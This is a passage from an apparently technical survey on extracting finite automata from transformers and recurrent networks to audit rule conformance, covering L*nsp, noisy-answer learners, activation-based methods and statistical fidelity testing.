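- If the model rejects z but some continuation of z is in its language, the continued string is the one. The model's label forbids stopping at z, and the hypothesis allows it.
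- If the model rejects z and every continuation of it, go back to the last prefix of z that the model could still complete. The model forbids the next symbol of z there, and the hypothesis allows it. Any accepted completion of that prefix carries this label.

There are finitely many DFAs with at most n states, so a finite set of accepted strings with their labels is enough to identify the right one. The proof doesn't give a fast way to find such a set.

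### Why the labels are not enough by themselves

The labels make some languages much faster to learn. If the language contains only one binary string of length N, a learner using plain membership queries may have to try 2ᴺ − 1 strings. With labels, it learns the first symbol from the empty prefix, the second from the next prefix, and so on, using at most N + 1 queries.

In other languages the labels for the next symbol carry no information. Bhattamishra and colleagues consider languages that consist of all binary strings ending in a secret suffix. Adding the secret to any prefix gives a string in the language, so both symbols are always permitted. If the secret has 40 symbols, there are about 1.1 trillion candidates, and a query of 100 symbols can rule out at most 61 of them. In the worst case a learner would need about 18 billion such queries to find a DFA with only 41 states. But if a language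 model has learned this language, any string it generates ends in the secret. L⋆nsp therefore also uses generative queries, which give the model a prefix and sample a completion.

Generated strings alone don't solve the problem either. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that learning DFAs efficiently from random labelled strings would break standard cryptography. Their argument takes any language L of strings with N symbols and adds one more symbol at the end, where 1 may follow any string of N symbols but 0 may follow only a string in L. The labels before that point are the same for every string, so the only useful label is whether 0 may come last, which is equivalent to whether the string is in L. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1994 that learning from such yes-or-no labels is as hard as problems like factoring certain large numbers. These are worst-case results, and Bhattamishra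 and colleagues note that heuristics often work in practice. L⋆nsp is efficient because it can both generate strings and query strings of its own choosing.

### How L⋆nsp works

L⋆nsp begins by sampling a set of strings from the model with their labels. It then closes the table as L⋆ does, builds a hypothesis, and compares the hypothesis with all the labels. When it finds a disagreement, it takes the first prefix x at which the labels differ and turns the difference into an ordinary counterexample:

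| Disagreement after the prefix x | How to get an ordinary counterexample |
|---|---|
| whether the string may end | use x itself |
| the model forbids σ next, the hypothesis allows it | follow the hypothesis from xσ to its nearest accepting state; the hypothesis accepts this string and the model rejects it |
| the model allows σ next, the hypothesis forbids it | complete xσ with one generative query; the model accepts this string and the hypothesis rejects it |

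From there the algorithm proceeds exactly as L⋆ does. In the running example, the model allows w after a, but the first hypothesis forbids it. The generative query starts from aw and returns an empty completion because the model may stop there. The counterexample is therefore aw, which gives the access string a and the suffix w as before.

The types of disagreement that occur depend on the language. For strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, any prefix can still become valid, so in the experiments L⋆nsp learned only from labels about where strings may end. For strings made of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any block may be empty, the first hypothesis accepts everything, and all corrections came from symbols the model forbids. For the bracket language with four types and depth three, 83 of 84 corrections came from symbols the model allows and the hypothesis forbids.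 Without generative queries, the algorithm would have had no efficient general way to make those corrections.

Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that L⋆nsp runs in polynomial time and is probably approximately correct. This means that, with high probability, the extracted automaton gets every label right on all but a small share of new strings from the model. The reasoning is that few wrong automata can agree with many random samples. There are at most N = 2ⁿ × nᵏⁿ⁺¹ DFAs with n states over k symbols. If the auditor wants an error rate of at most r and accepts a probability q of failing to get it, a standard bound gives a sufficient number of samples:

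m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/q)) / r.

With r and q both at 5 percent, the running example needs 256 strings. The bracket language with 86 states and eight symbols would need about 63,000, far more than the experiments required.

The guarantee weights strings by how often the model generates them. If the model produces a forbidden string once in a million samples, an automaton that misses it can still satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that the model's truncated support is regular. If it isn't, a generative query may never reach a point where the string can stop, although Bhattamishra and colleagues did not see this happen.

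### How many strings it takes in practice

To test the algorithm, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers with eight layers on strings from eleven regular languages. They sampled up to 1,000 strings from each model, using min-p with a fraction of 0.05, and repeated each extraction ten times. The average numbers of states for the bracket languages were:

| Bracket types, depth | States in the intended DFA | From 10 strings | From 100 strings | From 1,000 strings |
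|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2, 4 | 32 | 21.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 3, 3 | 41 | 32.5 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| 4, 3 | 86 | 37.4 | 85.6 | 86.0 |

They also ran plain L⋆ on three of these languages, omitting the one with three types, and it did not recover the full automaton for any of them, even with 1,000 strings. The comparison isolates the value of the labels, but it is a hard test for plain L⋆ because about 99.5 percent of the sampled strings were in the language. Plain L⋆ therefore received few rejected strings, and it had no other source of counterexamples. An auditor using L⋆ would normally search for counterexamples more actively. Bhattamishra and colleagues say they are not claiming that L⋆nsp is superior.

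A small sample can also make an imperfect model look correct. One transformer, trained on strings with an odd number of 1s, had not learned the rule exactly. With 10 or 100 strings, L⋆nsp always returned the intended two-state automaton. With 1,000 strings, the extracted automata averaged 18.3 states but varied widely. The reported averages imply that three of the ten runs still found no disagreement, so even with 1,000 strings an auditor could have concluded that the model followed its rule.

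The algorithm also found many more states than intended in the two sizes of the Byte Latent Transformer. Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled 100 strings for each rule, with top-p at 0.9:

| Rule in the prompt | Intended states | States from the 1-billion model | States from the 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10" repeated | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| no 000 | 4 | 7 | 35 |
| 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | 5 | 61 | 128 |
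| odd number of 1s | 2 | 31 | 39 |
| one bracket type, depth at most 4 | 6 | 53 | 99 |

By the counting argument above, an extracted automaton with more states than intended proves that the model deviates from the rule somewhere. But the number of states is a poor measure of how badly the model deviates. The larger model was more accurate overall, yet its automata had more states than the smaller model's for four of the five rules. An automaton needs extra states to treat even one long string as an exception, so the smaller model's automaton for repeated "10" had ten states even though it differed from the intended one on only two strings.

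### Cost

Most of the computation goes into closing the table. The number of cells is roughly the number of states times the number of suffixes times the number of symbols, and each new cell can require running the model on another string. With 1,000 states and 1,000 suffixes, the table has about 2 million cells for an alphabet of two symbols, 256 million for 256 byte values, and 50 billion for 50,000 tokens.

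This problem is worst when a model has learned its rule badly, because its mistakes are irregular and each irregularity can need its own states. Bhattamishra and colleagues report that poorly trained models typically had thousands of states, and that some runs had not finished after a day. The same problem occurred with the Byte Latent Transformer on two types of brackets nested up to four deep. Fewer than 30 percent of the larger model's strings followed the rule, compared with more than 90 percent for one type of bracket. L⋆nsp passed 1,000 states without finding an automaton consistent with its 100 samples. An intermediate automaton with 384 states got all the labels right on only about 64 percent of new strings. So extraction is most likely to fail on the models with the most errors, although the auditor can find errors in those models just by sampling.

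When a run doesn't finish, it can be hard to tell whether the language isn't regular or just needs a large automaton. In the 2023 competition, Muškardin and colleagues extracted automata from eleven networks that classified strings. Five behaved like DFAs with 2 to 9 states. For another, a DFA with 200 states had an error rate of 0.12 percent, and one with 7,708 states only reduced this to 0.075 percent, so they suspected that the network's language wasn't regular. They stopped KV early on three more networks and still got error rates of 0.014 percent or less. On another, learning went on practically without end, and stopping at different points didn't improve accuracy. An auditor can therefore use an unfinished automaton, but only after measuring how well it matches the model.

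Several measures make the extraction faster. L⋆ often needs the same string in more than one cell, as with aw in the running example, so Bhattamishra and colleagues store the answers for the 100,000 most recently used strings. They also suggest running many queries through the model as one batch, since their order within the closing step doesn't matter. And they restrict the alphabet, as in the experiments with the Byte Latent Transformer. But caching and batching don't change how the table grows, and a restricted alphabet leaves out the model's behavior on other symbols.

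Large vocabularies may be easier to handle because most symbols are forbidden at any given point. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) studies systems where, in every state, most inputs lead to a recognisable error. Standard learners scale badly here because they keep exploring what happens after errors. Giving the learner information about which inputs cause errors made learning about ten times faster when the information was limited, and several orders of magnitude faster when it was strong. A truncation rule provides similar information for a language model. One run of the model on a prefix shows every symbol that the rule removes, and all of those lead to the dead state without further queries. If only 20 of 50,000 tokens survive at a typical step, the 50 billion cells shrink to 20 million.

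### Wrong answers

So far every membership answer has been correct. This is realistic when the auditor can read the model's probabilities, but some services return only sampled text, so the auditor has to sample repeatedly to see which symbols can follow a prefix. In the running example, w has a probability of 0.1 after aw, so there is about a 12 percent chance that it won't appear in 20 samples. With 50 samples, the chance falls to 0.5 percent.

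A single wrong answer can remove a state from the extracted automaton or add one. If the auditor misses the second w, the cell for aww becomes a no, and aw gets the same row as the empty string. L⋆ then returns an exact copy of the guide, which hides the model's only fault. If the table wrongly lists waw as accepted, perhaps because a program mislabelled an event in a log, then wa matches no access string. L⋆ adds a fourth state for it, and the extracted automaton accepts strings such as waw that the model cannot generate. The extra state also invalidates the counting argument, so the auditor should recheck the two strings behind any surprising state, using new samples rather than stored answers.

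More samples help only if the errors are random. Chen and colleagues study "persistent errors", where the wrong answer is the more likely one. They asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether various binary numbers were divisible by three, 30 times for each number. For several numbers it was wrong more than half the time, so a majority vote over more answers would only make the wrong result more likely. This setting differs from an audit because the language model judges strings against a rule described in words, and its answers do not show what it can generate itself. But an auditor would face the same problem when using a language model to draft the guide or label events.

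To decide whether two strings lead to the same state, the CAPAL algorithm appends many suffixes to both and counts how often the answers differ, rather than relying on any single cell. If each answer is wrong with probability η, two equivalent strings will get different answers with probability 2η(1 − η), which is 18 percent when η is 0.1. CAPAL treats the strings as different only when the observed rate exceeds this by more than a margin for chance. With m suffixes and an allowed error probability α, the margin is √(ln(2/α)/(2m)), up to a fixed maximum.

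The test works well only when two states differ on many suffixes. Suppose two states differ on one suffix in a hundred and η is 0.1. The expected rate of disagreement rises only from 18 to 18.64 percent, and with α at 5 percent, the test needs about 45,000 suffixes to bring the margin below that difference. An auditor looking for rare exceptions to a rule might therefore miss them. CAPAL relies on counterexamples to separate such states and lets a counterexample override earlier answers.

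On a collection of DFAs with short English descriptions, CAPAL recovered more DFAs than plain L⋆ but could not fully compensate for a very unreliable teacher. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o, acting as the teacher, answered 15.6 percent of queries wrongly, and L⋆ recovered 7 percent of the DFAs exactly, compared with 25 percent for CAPAL. When GPT-4o wrote a program for each language and the program answered the queries, the error rate fell to 1.3 percent, and L⋆ recovered 68 percent and CAPAL 93 percent. Most of the gain came from better answers, which suggests that an auditor should work on making the answers to membership queries reliable before turning to a learner that tolerates noise.

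Long counterexamples lead to more queries and so to more errors. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2024), in *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning*, observed this even for a simple rule about the number of a's and b's. When answers are noisy, an auditor should therefore shorten a counterexample as far as possible before passing it to the learner.

CAPAL's proof of correctness assumes that the equivalence query is never wrong, which no test of a neural network can guarantee. *CEDAR* (2026), which uses CAPAL to learn skills for embodied agents from a language model, gets its counterexamples by carrying out the learned plan and checking whether it reaches the goal. It stops when a plan succeeds or the budget runs out. Chen and colleagues also tried equivalence queries that missed an existing counterexample up to 10 percent of the time. CAPAL still succeeded in roughly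 80 to 95 percent of runs, and in almost all of them when it repeated each query up to four times. But the misses in that experiment were independent of each other, and repeating an auditor's tests won't help if they never produce the kind of string on which the model fails.

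## Extracting an automaton from the model's internal states

Querying uses only the model's outputs. An auditor who has the model's weights can also read its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a string. In a recurrent network, the state vector after a prefix determines how the network will process the rest of the string. If two prefixes lead to the same vector, any continuation will produce the same outputs after either prefix, so the two belong in the same state of the extracted automaton. Queries alone can't establish this, because the auditor would have to try every continuation. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), a study of recurrent networks that learn to track parity, builds automata by merging sequences into one state when their activations coincide.

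In many trained networks, equivalent prefixes have vectors that are close together but not identical, so the auditor needs a way to decide which vectors to group.

### Fixing the groups in advance

Omlin and Giles's 1996 method first divides the space of vectors into equal cells. It then starts from the network's initial vector and computes the next vector for each symbol. The first vector to reach a cell represents that cell and determines whether the corresponding state accepts and where its transitions lead. The method doesn't explore later vectors that land in the same cell.

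Suppose a recurrent classifier accepts the same strings as the model in the running example, and its vectors for the empty string and for a share a cell. The method reaches the empty string first, so it uses that string's vector to represent the cell. From that vector, a leads back to the same cell and w leads to rejection. The extracted automaton therefore accepts only strings of a's, and the method never runs aw on the network. Smaller cells avoid this mistake but can split a single state into several. If the vector shifts slightly with every approval, then a, aa and aaa can end up in three different cells although the same strings may follow each of them. Minimisation would merge the three states, but only if the exploration finishes.

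Extracting an automaton by dividing each dimension of the state vector into intervals often doesn't finish. Even with two intervals per dimension, a vector of 50 numbers has 2⁵⁰ cells, or about a quadrillion. When Weiss and colleagues tried this on modern recurrent networks, they got automata with tens of thousands of states, many of which still lacked transitions after 500 seconds.

Clustering needs far fewer groups because it follows the vectors that the network produces. The k-means algorithm places k centres among a sample of vectors so that the vectors lie close to their nearest centre, and each centre becomes a state. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) used a version in which a vote among the vectors in a cluster determines whether the state accepts and where each symbol leads. Voting makes the result less dependent on a single representative,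 but it also removes rare exceptions, which may be what the auditor is looking for. The auditor also has to choose k in advance, usually by trying several values and keeping the automaton that agrees best with the network. Closeness is only a rough guide to behaviour, because two nearby vectors can lead to different answers a few symbols later.

### Refining the groups during extraction

The method that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2018 starts with a single group and splits it only when necessary. L⋆ proposes a hypothesis based on the network's answers, while the grouping of vectors defines a second automaton. Wherever the two automata differ, at least one of them is wrong about the network, and running a string on the network shows which. This comparison replaces the equivalence query:

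1. Put all vectors in one cell and let L⋆ propose a hypothesis.
2. Explore the cells as Omlin and Giles did, and follow the same strings through the hypothesis.
3. If the network and the hypothesis disagree on one of these strings, return it to L⋆ as a counterexample.
4. If two strings x and y reach the same cell but different states of the hypothesis, find a suffix s that separates those states and run xs and ys on the network. If the hypothesis is wrong about either string, return that string as a counterexample. If it is right about both, the network distinguishes x from y, so split the cell and explore again.
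5. If no conflict remains, accept the hypothesis.

Suppose the hypothesis is an exact copy of the guide, which is the mistake that hid the model's only fault earlier. In the network, the same strings can follow a and aw, so their vectors may well share a cell. The copy puts a and aw in different states, which the suffix w separates, so step 4 runs aw and aww on the network. The network accepts both, but the copy rejects aww. The activations have therefore led directly to a counterexample, although the model rarely generates such strings.

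To split a cell, Weiss and colleagues fit a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible margin. Each split adds one cell, however long the vectors are. A bad split cannot add a false state to the final automaton, because L⋆ gets all its answers from the network. But if cells are too large, the search can end too early. In the running example, the first hypothesis accepts only strings of a's. One split separates w from the empty string and a. The search then stops at a, because a's cell already has a representative, and the wrong hypothesis passes.

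Weiss and colleagues guard against this in two ways. They make the first split much finer, cutting the space along up to ten dimensions at once. For small languages, they also try 100 random strings of up to ten symbols before accepting a hypothesis. About 36 percent of such strings would refute the hypothesis above. Without these precautions, most of their extractions stopped at about two states, and agreement with the networks fell from 88–100 percent to 54–75 percent.

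Their first test used the Tomita languages, seven small languages over two symbols that Masaru Tomita published in 1982 and that are now the standard benchmark. The method recovered each language in under a second from networks with 50 hidden values. They then generated 30 random DFAs and trained 180 networks on them, half LSTMs and half GRUs, two common kinds of recurrent network. The table shows averages for some of the LSTMs, all trained on languages with three symbols. The percentages show how often the extracted automaton agreed with the network on strings of length 100.

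| States in the target, hidden size | Refinement | Equal cells | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 states, size 50 | 10.8 states, 7 s, 100% | 16,868 states, 100 s, 100% | 4.5 states, 49 s, 85% |
| 10 states, size 50 | 67.8 states, 31 s, 88% | 77,538 states, 435 s, 97% of the 44% of strings it could process | 6.4 states, 53 s, 65% |
| 10 states, size 500 | 10.0 states, 16 s, 100% | 64,720 states, 503 s, could process no strings | 11.6 states, 251 s, 89% |

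Refinement worked better on the large networks than on the small ones. The small networks had learned the ten-state languages to only 91 percent accuracy, so the difficulty came from their irregular behaviour rather than from the length of the vectors. Larger values of k might have improved the k-means results somewhat, since Weiss and colleagues tried values only up to 31 and the best value averaged 27 or more for most of the ten-state languages. On GRUs trained on five-state languages, k-means agreed with the network almost perfectly, and Weiss and colleagues leave open why it did so much worse on LSTMs.

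Activations help most when random strings rarely reveal a mistake. On the Tomita languages, random strings alone found all the counterexamples. They weren't enough for balanced brackets mixed with letters, because a random string over 28 symbols seldom contains nested brackets that balance. In 400 seconds, random search produced automata that handled brackets nested two deep for a GRU and three deep for an LSTM, while refinement reached a depth of eight for both.

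But activations don't reduce the work of filling L⋆'s table. Weiss and colleagues also tried networks that had learned harder languages to less than 80 percent accuracy. For LSTMs of size 50, when the time limit was raised from 50 to 1,000 seconds, the average automaton grew from 116 to 810 states, but its agreement with the network rose only from about 85 to 90 percent. Checking a hypothesis took under 1.5 seconds on average, while a single table update could take more than five minutes. The automaton defined by the cells stayed at about 66 percent agreement, so when time runs out, the auditor should keep L⋆'s last hypothesis rather than that automaton.

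The method also works on recurrent language models with an added dead state. Weiss and colleagues apply the same cutoff at each step as Hewitt and colleagues, and send every symbol whose probability is below it to the dead state. This is necessary because the network keeps computing vectors after a forbidden symbol. In the running example, its vector after w might resemble its vector after aw, although aw is in the model's language and w is not.

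### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Merrill and Tsilivis's own method needs neither L⋆ nor equivalence queries. The auditor runs a sample of strings on the network and records, for each prefix, the vector and whether the network accepts. The prefixes form a tree in which every prefix is a state and each symbol leads to a longer prefix. This tree reproduces the network's answers on the sample, but it has no loops and so rejects every string outside it. The method creates loops by merging two states when the network accepts both or rejects both, and their vectors h and h′ point in nearly the same direction:

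cos(h, h′) > 1 − κ.

The tolerance κ is usually 0.01. It is this small because the hidden values of a simple recurrent network tend to approach +1 or −1 during training. Two vectors of 100 such values that differ in one place have a cosine of (99 − 1)/100, or 0.98. A tolerance of 0.01 keeps them apart while allowing small deviations from ±1.

With the sample strings aww and wa, the tree for the running example has six states. If the vectors after a, aw and aww are similar, merging their states produces one state with a loop on w, as in the model's automaton. If κ is too large, the method also merges the states for the empty string and a, since the network accepts both strings. The merged state has two transitions on w, one to an accepting state and one to a rejecting state. A nondeterministic automaton accepts a string if any path accepts it, so this one accepts w, even though the sample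 records that the network rejects w. Checking only whether two states have the same answer before merging them does not prevent this.

It is therefore safer to make κ too small than too large. On the language (ab)*, Merrill and Tsilivis found that κ = 0.5 produced an automaton that accepted only the empty string. With κ = 0.01, they got a correct automaton with many redundant states, which minimisation reduced to the correct two states. With 300 sample strings of length ten, the method recovered six of the seven Tomita languages in every run. On the other, it recovered the exact automaton in three of five runs and averaged 99.6 percent agreement, compared with 57 percent for k-means. These languages have only two symbols and few states, and Merrill and Tsilivis leave larger languages to future work.

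They also found that extraction became easier when they kept training a network that already made no mistakes on its validation set. For one language, extraction needed far fewer sample strings after 20 epochs (passes through the training data) than after two. The extra training appears to draw the vectors of equivalent prefixes together. So two networks that accept the same strings, and therefore answer membership queries identically, can differ in how easily an automaton can be extracted from their activations.

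### Transformers

A transformer's final vector after a prefix determines the current output but not all later outputs, because the transformer also uses information from earlier positions when it processes the next symbol. Two prefixes can therefore have the same final vector but lead to different outputs later. A classifier for the running example could have the same final vector after the empty string and after *a*, because it accepts both. A language model has to assign different probabilities to *w* after these prefixes, so its final vectors must differ. But even a language model's final vectors may be the same for two states that allow the same next symbols with the same probabilities and differ only in what follows those symbols.

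Zhang and colleagues deal with this by training a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then applying Weiss and colleagues' method to the recurrent network. The training penalises answers that differ from the transformer's, as well as the distance between the recurrent network's final state and the transformer's final vector. Without the distance penalty, agreement between the extracted automaton and the transformer fell from 97 to 93 percent on one Tomita language and from 76 to 51 percent on another. The extracted automaton for each language agreed with the transformer on every test string in eight of the sixteen cases, the same eight languages that the transformer had learned perfectly.

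The disadvantage is that L⋆ gets its answers from the imitation, so the imitation's mistakes can become states of the automaton. On one of the harder languages, using a GRU instead of a simple recurrent network as the imitation lowered agreement from 76 to 68 percent. Zhang and colleagues extracted automata with around 30 states for languages that the transformer had failed to learn, which they take as a sign that transformers memorise sequences. But some of those states could just as well come from the imitation's mistakes. An auditor could check by giving the transformer the strings that led L⋆ to add those states.

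In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) argue that the imitation is unnecessary. If a transformer recognises a regular language, it must in effect compute the automaton's state, although it does so from the whole prefix instead of updating a previous state. They apply the refinement method directly to the activations just before the output layer. They also extend L⋆ to Moore machines, which are like DFAs except that each state can carry any of several labels. A label can list the permitted next symbols, so the method can use a language model's next-symbol labels.

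They tested this on transformers with one layer and vectors of 16 numbers, trained on strings of 32 symbols. For six simple languages, they recovered the intended automaton in 17 of 18 runs, each in 0.3 seconds or less. On Parity, however, the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and near the end of strings of length 100 they were right only 46 percent of the time, no better than chance. The extraction still returned the exact Parity automaton in two of three runs, because its search covered only short strings, on which the transformer was still correct. An auditor who compared that automaton with the guide would find no difference and would miss the model's errors on long strings.

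The same method can exactly describe a simple but wrong language that a transformer has learned. Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers to recognise strings made only of 1s but showed them only such strings. The extracted automata had no dead state and matched the transformers' labels throughout the test strings, including the last ten labels of each string, which the transformers got wrong.

Whether larger transformers have activations that correspond to automaton states seems to depend on the task. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) examined GPT-2 models that write out intermediate steps while tracking a state. Neurons in a late layer fell into groups that matched the automaton's transition rules, and there was evidence of an automaton in models from the smallest GPT-2 to GPT-2 large. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) studied a small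 transformer trained on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes with an unobserved state. Its attention layer instead collected recent observations into a vector, and its output layer closely matched the theoretical predictor for a window of eight observations. With two symbols, such a window can hold 256 different sequences. If a model worked this way in the running example, grouping its activations could split one state into dozens.

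### Choosing between activations and queries

An auditor can use activations to suggest which strings to test or to define the automaton's states. The refinement method uses them only to suggest strings, so misleading activations can waste time or hide a counterexample but cannot create a false state. Equal cells, clustering and state merging use activations to define the states, so any mistake in grouping them becomes a mistake in the automaton. Using activations only to suggest strings is therefore safer for an audit. State merging is still useful when the auditor has only a fixed set of recorded strings and activations and can't query the model again.

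Recorded activations can also save work when the auditor compares truncation rules. The vectors and raw scores for a given prefix don't depend on the rule, so the auditor can record them once and relabel the same prefix tree for top-p at 0.9 and at 0.95. L⋆ can reuse stored scores too, but a different rule usually requires queries on new strings.

An auditor cannot read the activations of a hosted model that returns only text or probabilities. Activations are also of limited use when the audit covers a whole system, with a mask or an output filter around the model, because they describe only the network. Membership answers then have to come from the complete system. If the auditor's downloaded weights differ from the deployed version, the activations may lead the auditor to test strings on which the two versions behave differently.

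For large language models, querying is better tested than using the activations, even when the activations are available. Bhattamishra and colleagues extracted automata by querying a model with seven billion parameters, while Zhang and colleagues worked with vectors of 32 numbers and Adriaensen and Maene with vectors of 16.

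## Testing whether the extracted automaton matches the model

An extraction ends when the learner finds no more contradictions, runs out of time or reaches a limit on the number of states. In each case, the auditor still does not know how well the automaton predicts the model's answers on new strings. Without knowing this, the auditor cannot learn anything about the model by comparing the automaton with the guide. For example, an auditor could skip the extraction, submit a copy of the guide as the extracted automaton, and get perfect conformance for any model.

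During extraction, testing replaces the equivalence query of L⋆, so the auditor needs only one string on which the automaton and the model disagree, and can look for it anywhere. After extraction, the auditor uses testing to estimate how often the two disagree, which requires strings drawn from a stated distribution.

### Where to look for disagreements

The simplest test uses uniformly random strings, and it works well in the running example. About 41 percent of ten-symbol strings begin with a and contain ww, so a random one has a 41 percent chance of exposing the extraction that wrongly copied the guide. A string sampled from the model has only a 2.1 percent chance, or 17.5 percent if the auditor also compares next-symbol labels. But uniformly random strings work badly when the model forbids most symbols, because they soon reach the dead state and test nothing else. If the model permits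 20 of 50,000 tokens at each step, it permits only about one in six million random pairs of tokens.

Strings sampled from the model never have this problem, and they reveal the errors that users are most likely to see. But they miss rare errors. Without the labels, they also miss any string that the automaton wrongly accepts.

Other tests use the extracted automaton to choose the strings. The most thorough is the W-method, which Chow published in 1978 for checking program designs. It requires an upper limit m on the number of states in the model's minimal DFA. If the extracted automaton has n states, each test string consists of three parts:

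1. an access string and one more symbol, so that the tests use every transition
2. any string of up to m − n symbols, to reach states that the automaton may lack
3. a suffix from a set that can tell all the automaton's states apart

If the model has at most m states and agrees with the automaton on every test string, the two are equivalent. For the mistaken copy of the guide, the suffixes are the empty string and w. With m = 3, the second part is always empty, so combining the six transitions with the two suffixes gives ten different strings. One of them, aww, exposes the mistake.

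The second part makes the W-method require a lot of computation. Allowing ten extra states in this example raises the number of combinations from 12 to about 25,000. With 256 byte values instead of two symbols, and the same three states and two suffixes, allowing just two extra states requires about 101 million combinations. The auditor also has no good way to choose m. A model that breaks the rule may need more states than the guide, so the guide's number of states is not a safe limit.

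Variants that need less computation do not provide the proof. The random-W method starts from each access string, adds a random sequence of symbols, and ends with a random suffix from the set. It visits every known state, including those that random strings seldom reach, but can miss a fault that only a few continuations expose. A transition-focused test walks through the automaton and mostly picks symbols that lead to a different state. This helps when many symbols leave the state unchanged, such as letters between brackets, but it does little to find faults in how the model handles those symbols.

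### Comparisons on recurrent networks

In *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, Muškardin (2024) reports a comparison he and his colleagues first published in 2022. They trained recurrent networks on the seven Tomita languages until the networks made no mistakes on the training and validation data. They then ran L⋆ with three kinds of test: the refinement method of Weiss and colleagues, uniformly random strings, and tests guided by the automaton. Each extraction had a 500-second limit. The table compares the number of states in each extracted automaton with the number in the minimal DFA for that language.

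| Language | Intended states | Refinement | Random strings | Guided by the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| Tomita 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| Tomita 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| Tomita 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tomita 5 | 4 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| Tomita 6 | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| Tomita 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

The guided tests showed that the network had not learned Tomita 3, but an auditor using either of the first two tests would have extracted exactly the intended automaton and concluded that the network had learned the language. Muškardin treats the larger automata as more accurate. L⋆ never finds more states than the model has, so a larger automaton does capture more of the network's distinctions. But the number of states doesn't measure how often the automaton and the network agree, and many of the extra states may matter only for unusual strings.

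In a separate run on Tomita 3, the guided tests needed 1,428 strings to refute the intended five-state automaton, and then between 4 and 124 to refute each of the next six automata. Random testing needed 33,929 strings to refute the same five-state automaton and more than 20,000 for each of the next two. The guided tests found so much more because, once the learner has found one of the network's errors, its new states give them a starting point close to other errors, which random testing doesn't use.

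On a language of balanced brackets mixed with letters, random strings produced two counterexamples and then no more. In six attempts, Random-W needed 15 to 354 strings to refute the resulting automaton, with an average of 166. The transition-focused test needed between 1 and 14. Both tests also refuted the automaton from the refinement method, Random-W within five seconds and the transition-focused test within 0.03 seconds.

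In the 2023 extraction competition, Muškardin and colleagues found that automata with excellent scores can still have counterexamples. One automaton with 8 states made no errors on the organisers' hidden test strings, but a stronger test led to an automaton with 10 states. Another, with 18 states, had an error rate of 0.0002 percent, but the stronger test found many counterexamples and the automaton grew substantially.

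### How many strings a test needs

Suppose an automaton disagrees with the model on more than a share ε of strings. The probability that m independent random strings all miss the disagreement is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). During an extraction, the auditor tests several automata in turn, and each test is another chance to accept a bad one. Angluin's solution is to allow the i-th test a failure probability of only δ/2ⁱ. These probabilities add up to at most δ, however many tests there are. Solving for the number of strings in the i-th test gives

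mᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first test needs 369 strings and the tenth needs 993. If a test finds no disagreement, the auditor can stop and state with 95 percent confidence that the automaton disagrees with the model on at most 1 percent of strings.

The auditor has to draw new strings for each test. L⋆ needs at most 86 tests for the bracket language with 86 states, and with ε and δ both at 5 percent, even the last test requires only 1,253 new strings. The earlier bound for that language was much higher, at about 63,000 strings, because it applies even if the learner uses the same strings for learning and testing.

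An unfinished automaton usually fails such a test, so the auditor has to count its disagreements with the model on a fixed number of new strings. If they disagree on 5 of 1,000 strings, the estimated disagreement rate is 0.5 percent, but the 95 percent upper limit is about 1.05 percent. Later calculations should use the upper limit.

All these figures hold only for the distribution of strings that the auditor sampled. In the running example, the copy of the guide would satisfy a 3 percent error limit on the model's own strings, although it is wrong on 41 percent of uniformly random strings with ten symbols. In the bracket experiment, Muškardin set ε to 0.001, which means that finding a counterexample by random sampling should take at least 1,000 strings on average. The guided tests needed far fewer, which doesn't contradict the guarantee because they used different strings. He warns that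 such guarantees can give "a false sense of security" when the sampled strings don't match actual use.

For a language model, the natural test distribution is that of the strings it generates under the deployed truncation rule, and Bhattamishra and colleagues state their guarantee for that distribution. A classifier doesn't generate strings, so the auditor might use recorded inputs. The auditor can also mix two sources. If half the strings come from each and the automaton and model disagree on at most 1 percent overall, then they disagree on at most 2 percent from either source.

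Guided tests don't provide this guarantee, because their distribution changes whenever the automaton does. An auditor can therefore use guided tests to improve the automaton and then measure the final version's fidelity on an independent sample.

### The error budget

The auditor can now work out how far a fidelity figure allows a conclusion about the model. Every string on which the three objects don't all agree belongs to one of three groups:

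| Group | Share of strings | Extracted automaton and guide | Model and extracted automaton | Model and guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed errors | c | disagree | agree | disagree |
| False alarms | f | disagree | disagree | agree |
| Missed errors | u | agree | disagree | disagree |

The automaton's disagreement with the guide is c + f, and the model's is c + u. The difference between them is u − f. The infidelity, meaning the disagreement between the model and the extracted automaton, is f + u, so the difference can never be larger than the infidelity:

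|d(model, guide) − d(extracted automaton, guide)| ≤ d(model, extracted automaton).

Suppose the extracted automaton disagrees with the guide on 0.5 percent of strings, and the fidelity test shows that it disagrees with the model on at most 1 percent. The model could then disagree with the guide on anywhere from 0 to 1.5 percent of strings. If all the differences between the automaton and the guide are false alarms, the model may match the guide on every string. If they are all real and the extraction has missed another 1 percent, the model disagrees with the guide three times as often as the automaton does. The auditor therefore can't tell from the 0.5 percent figure whether the model breaks the rule at all.

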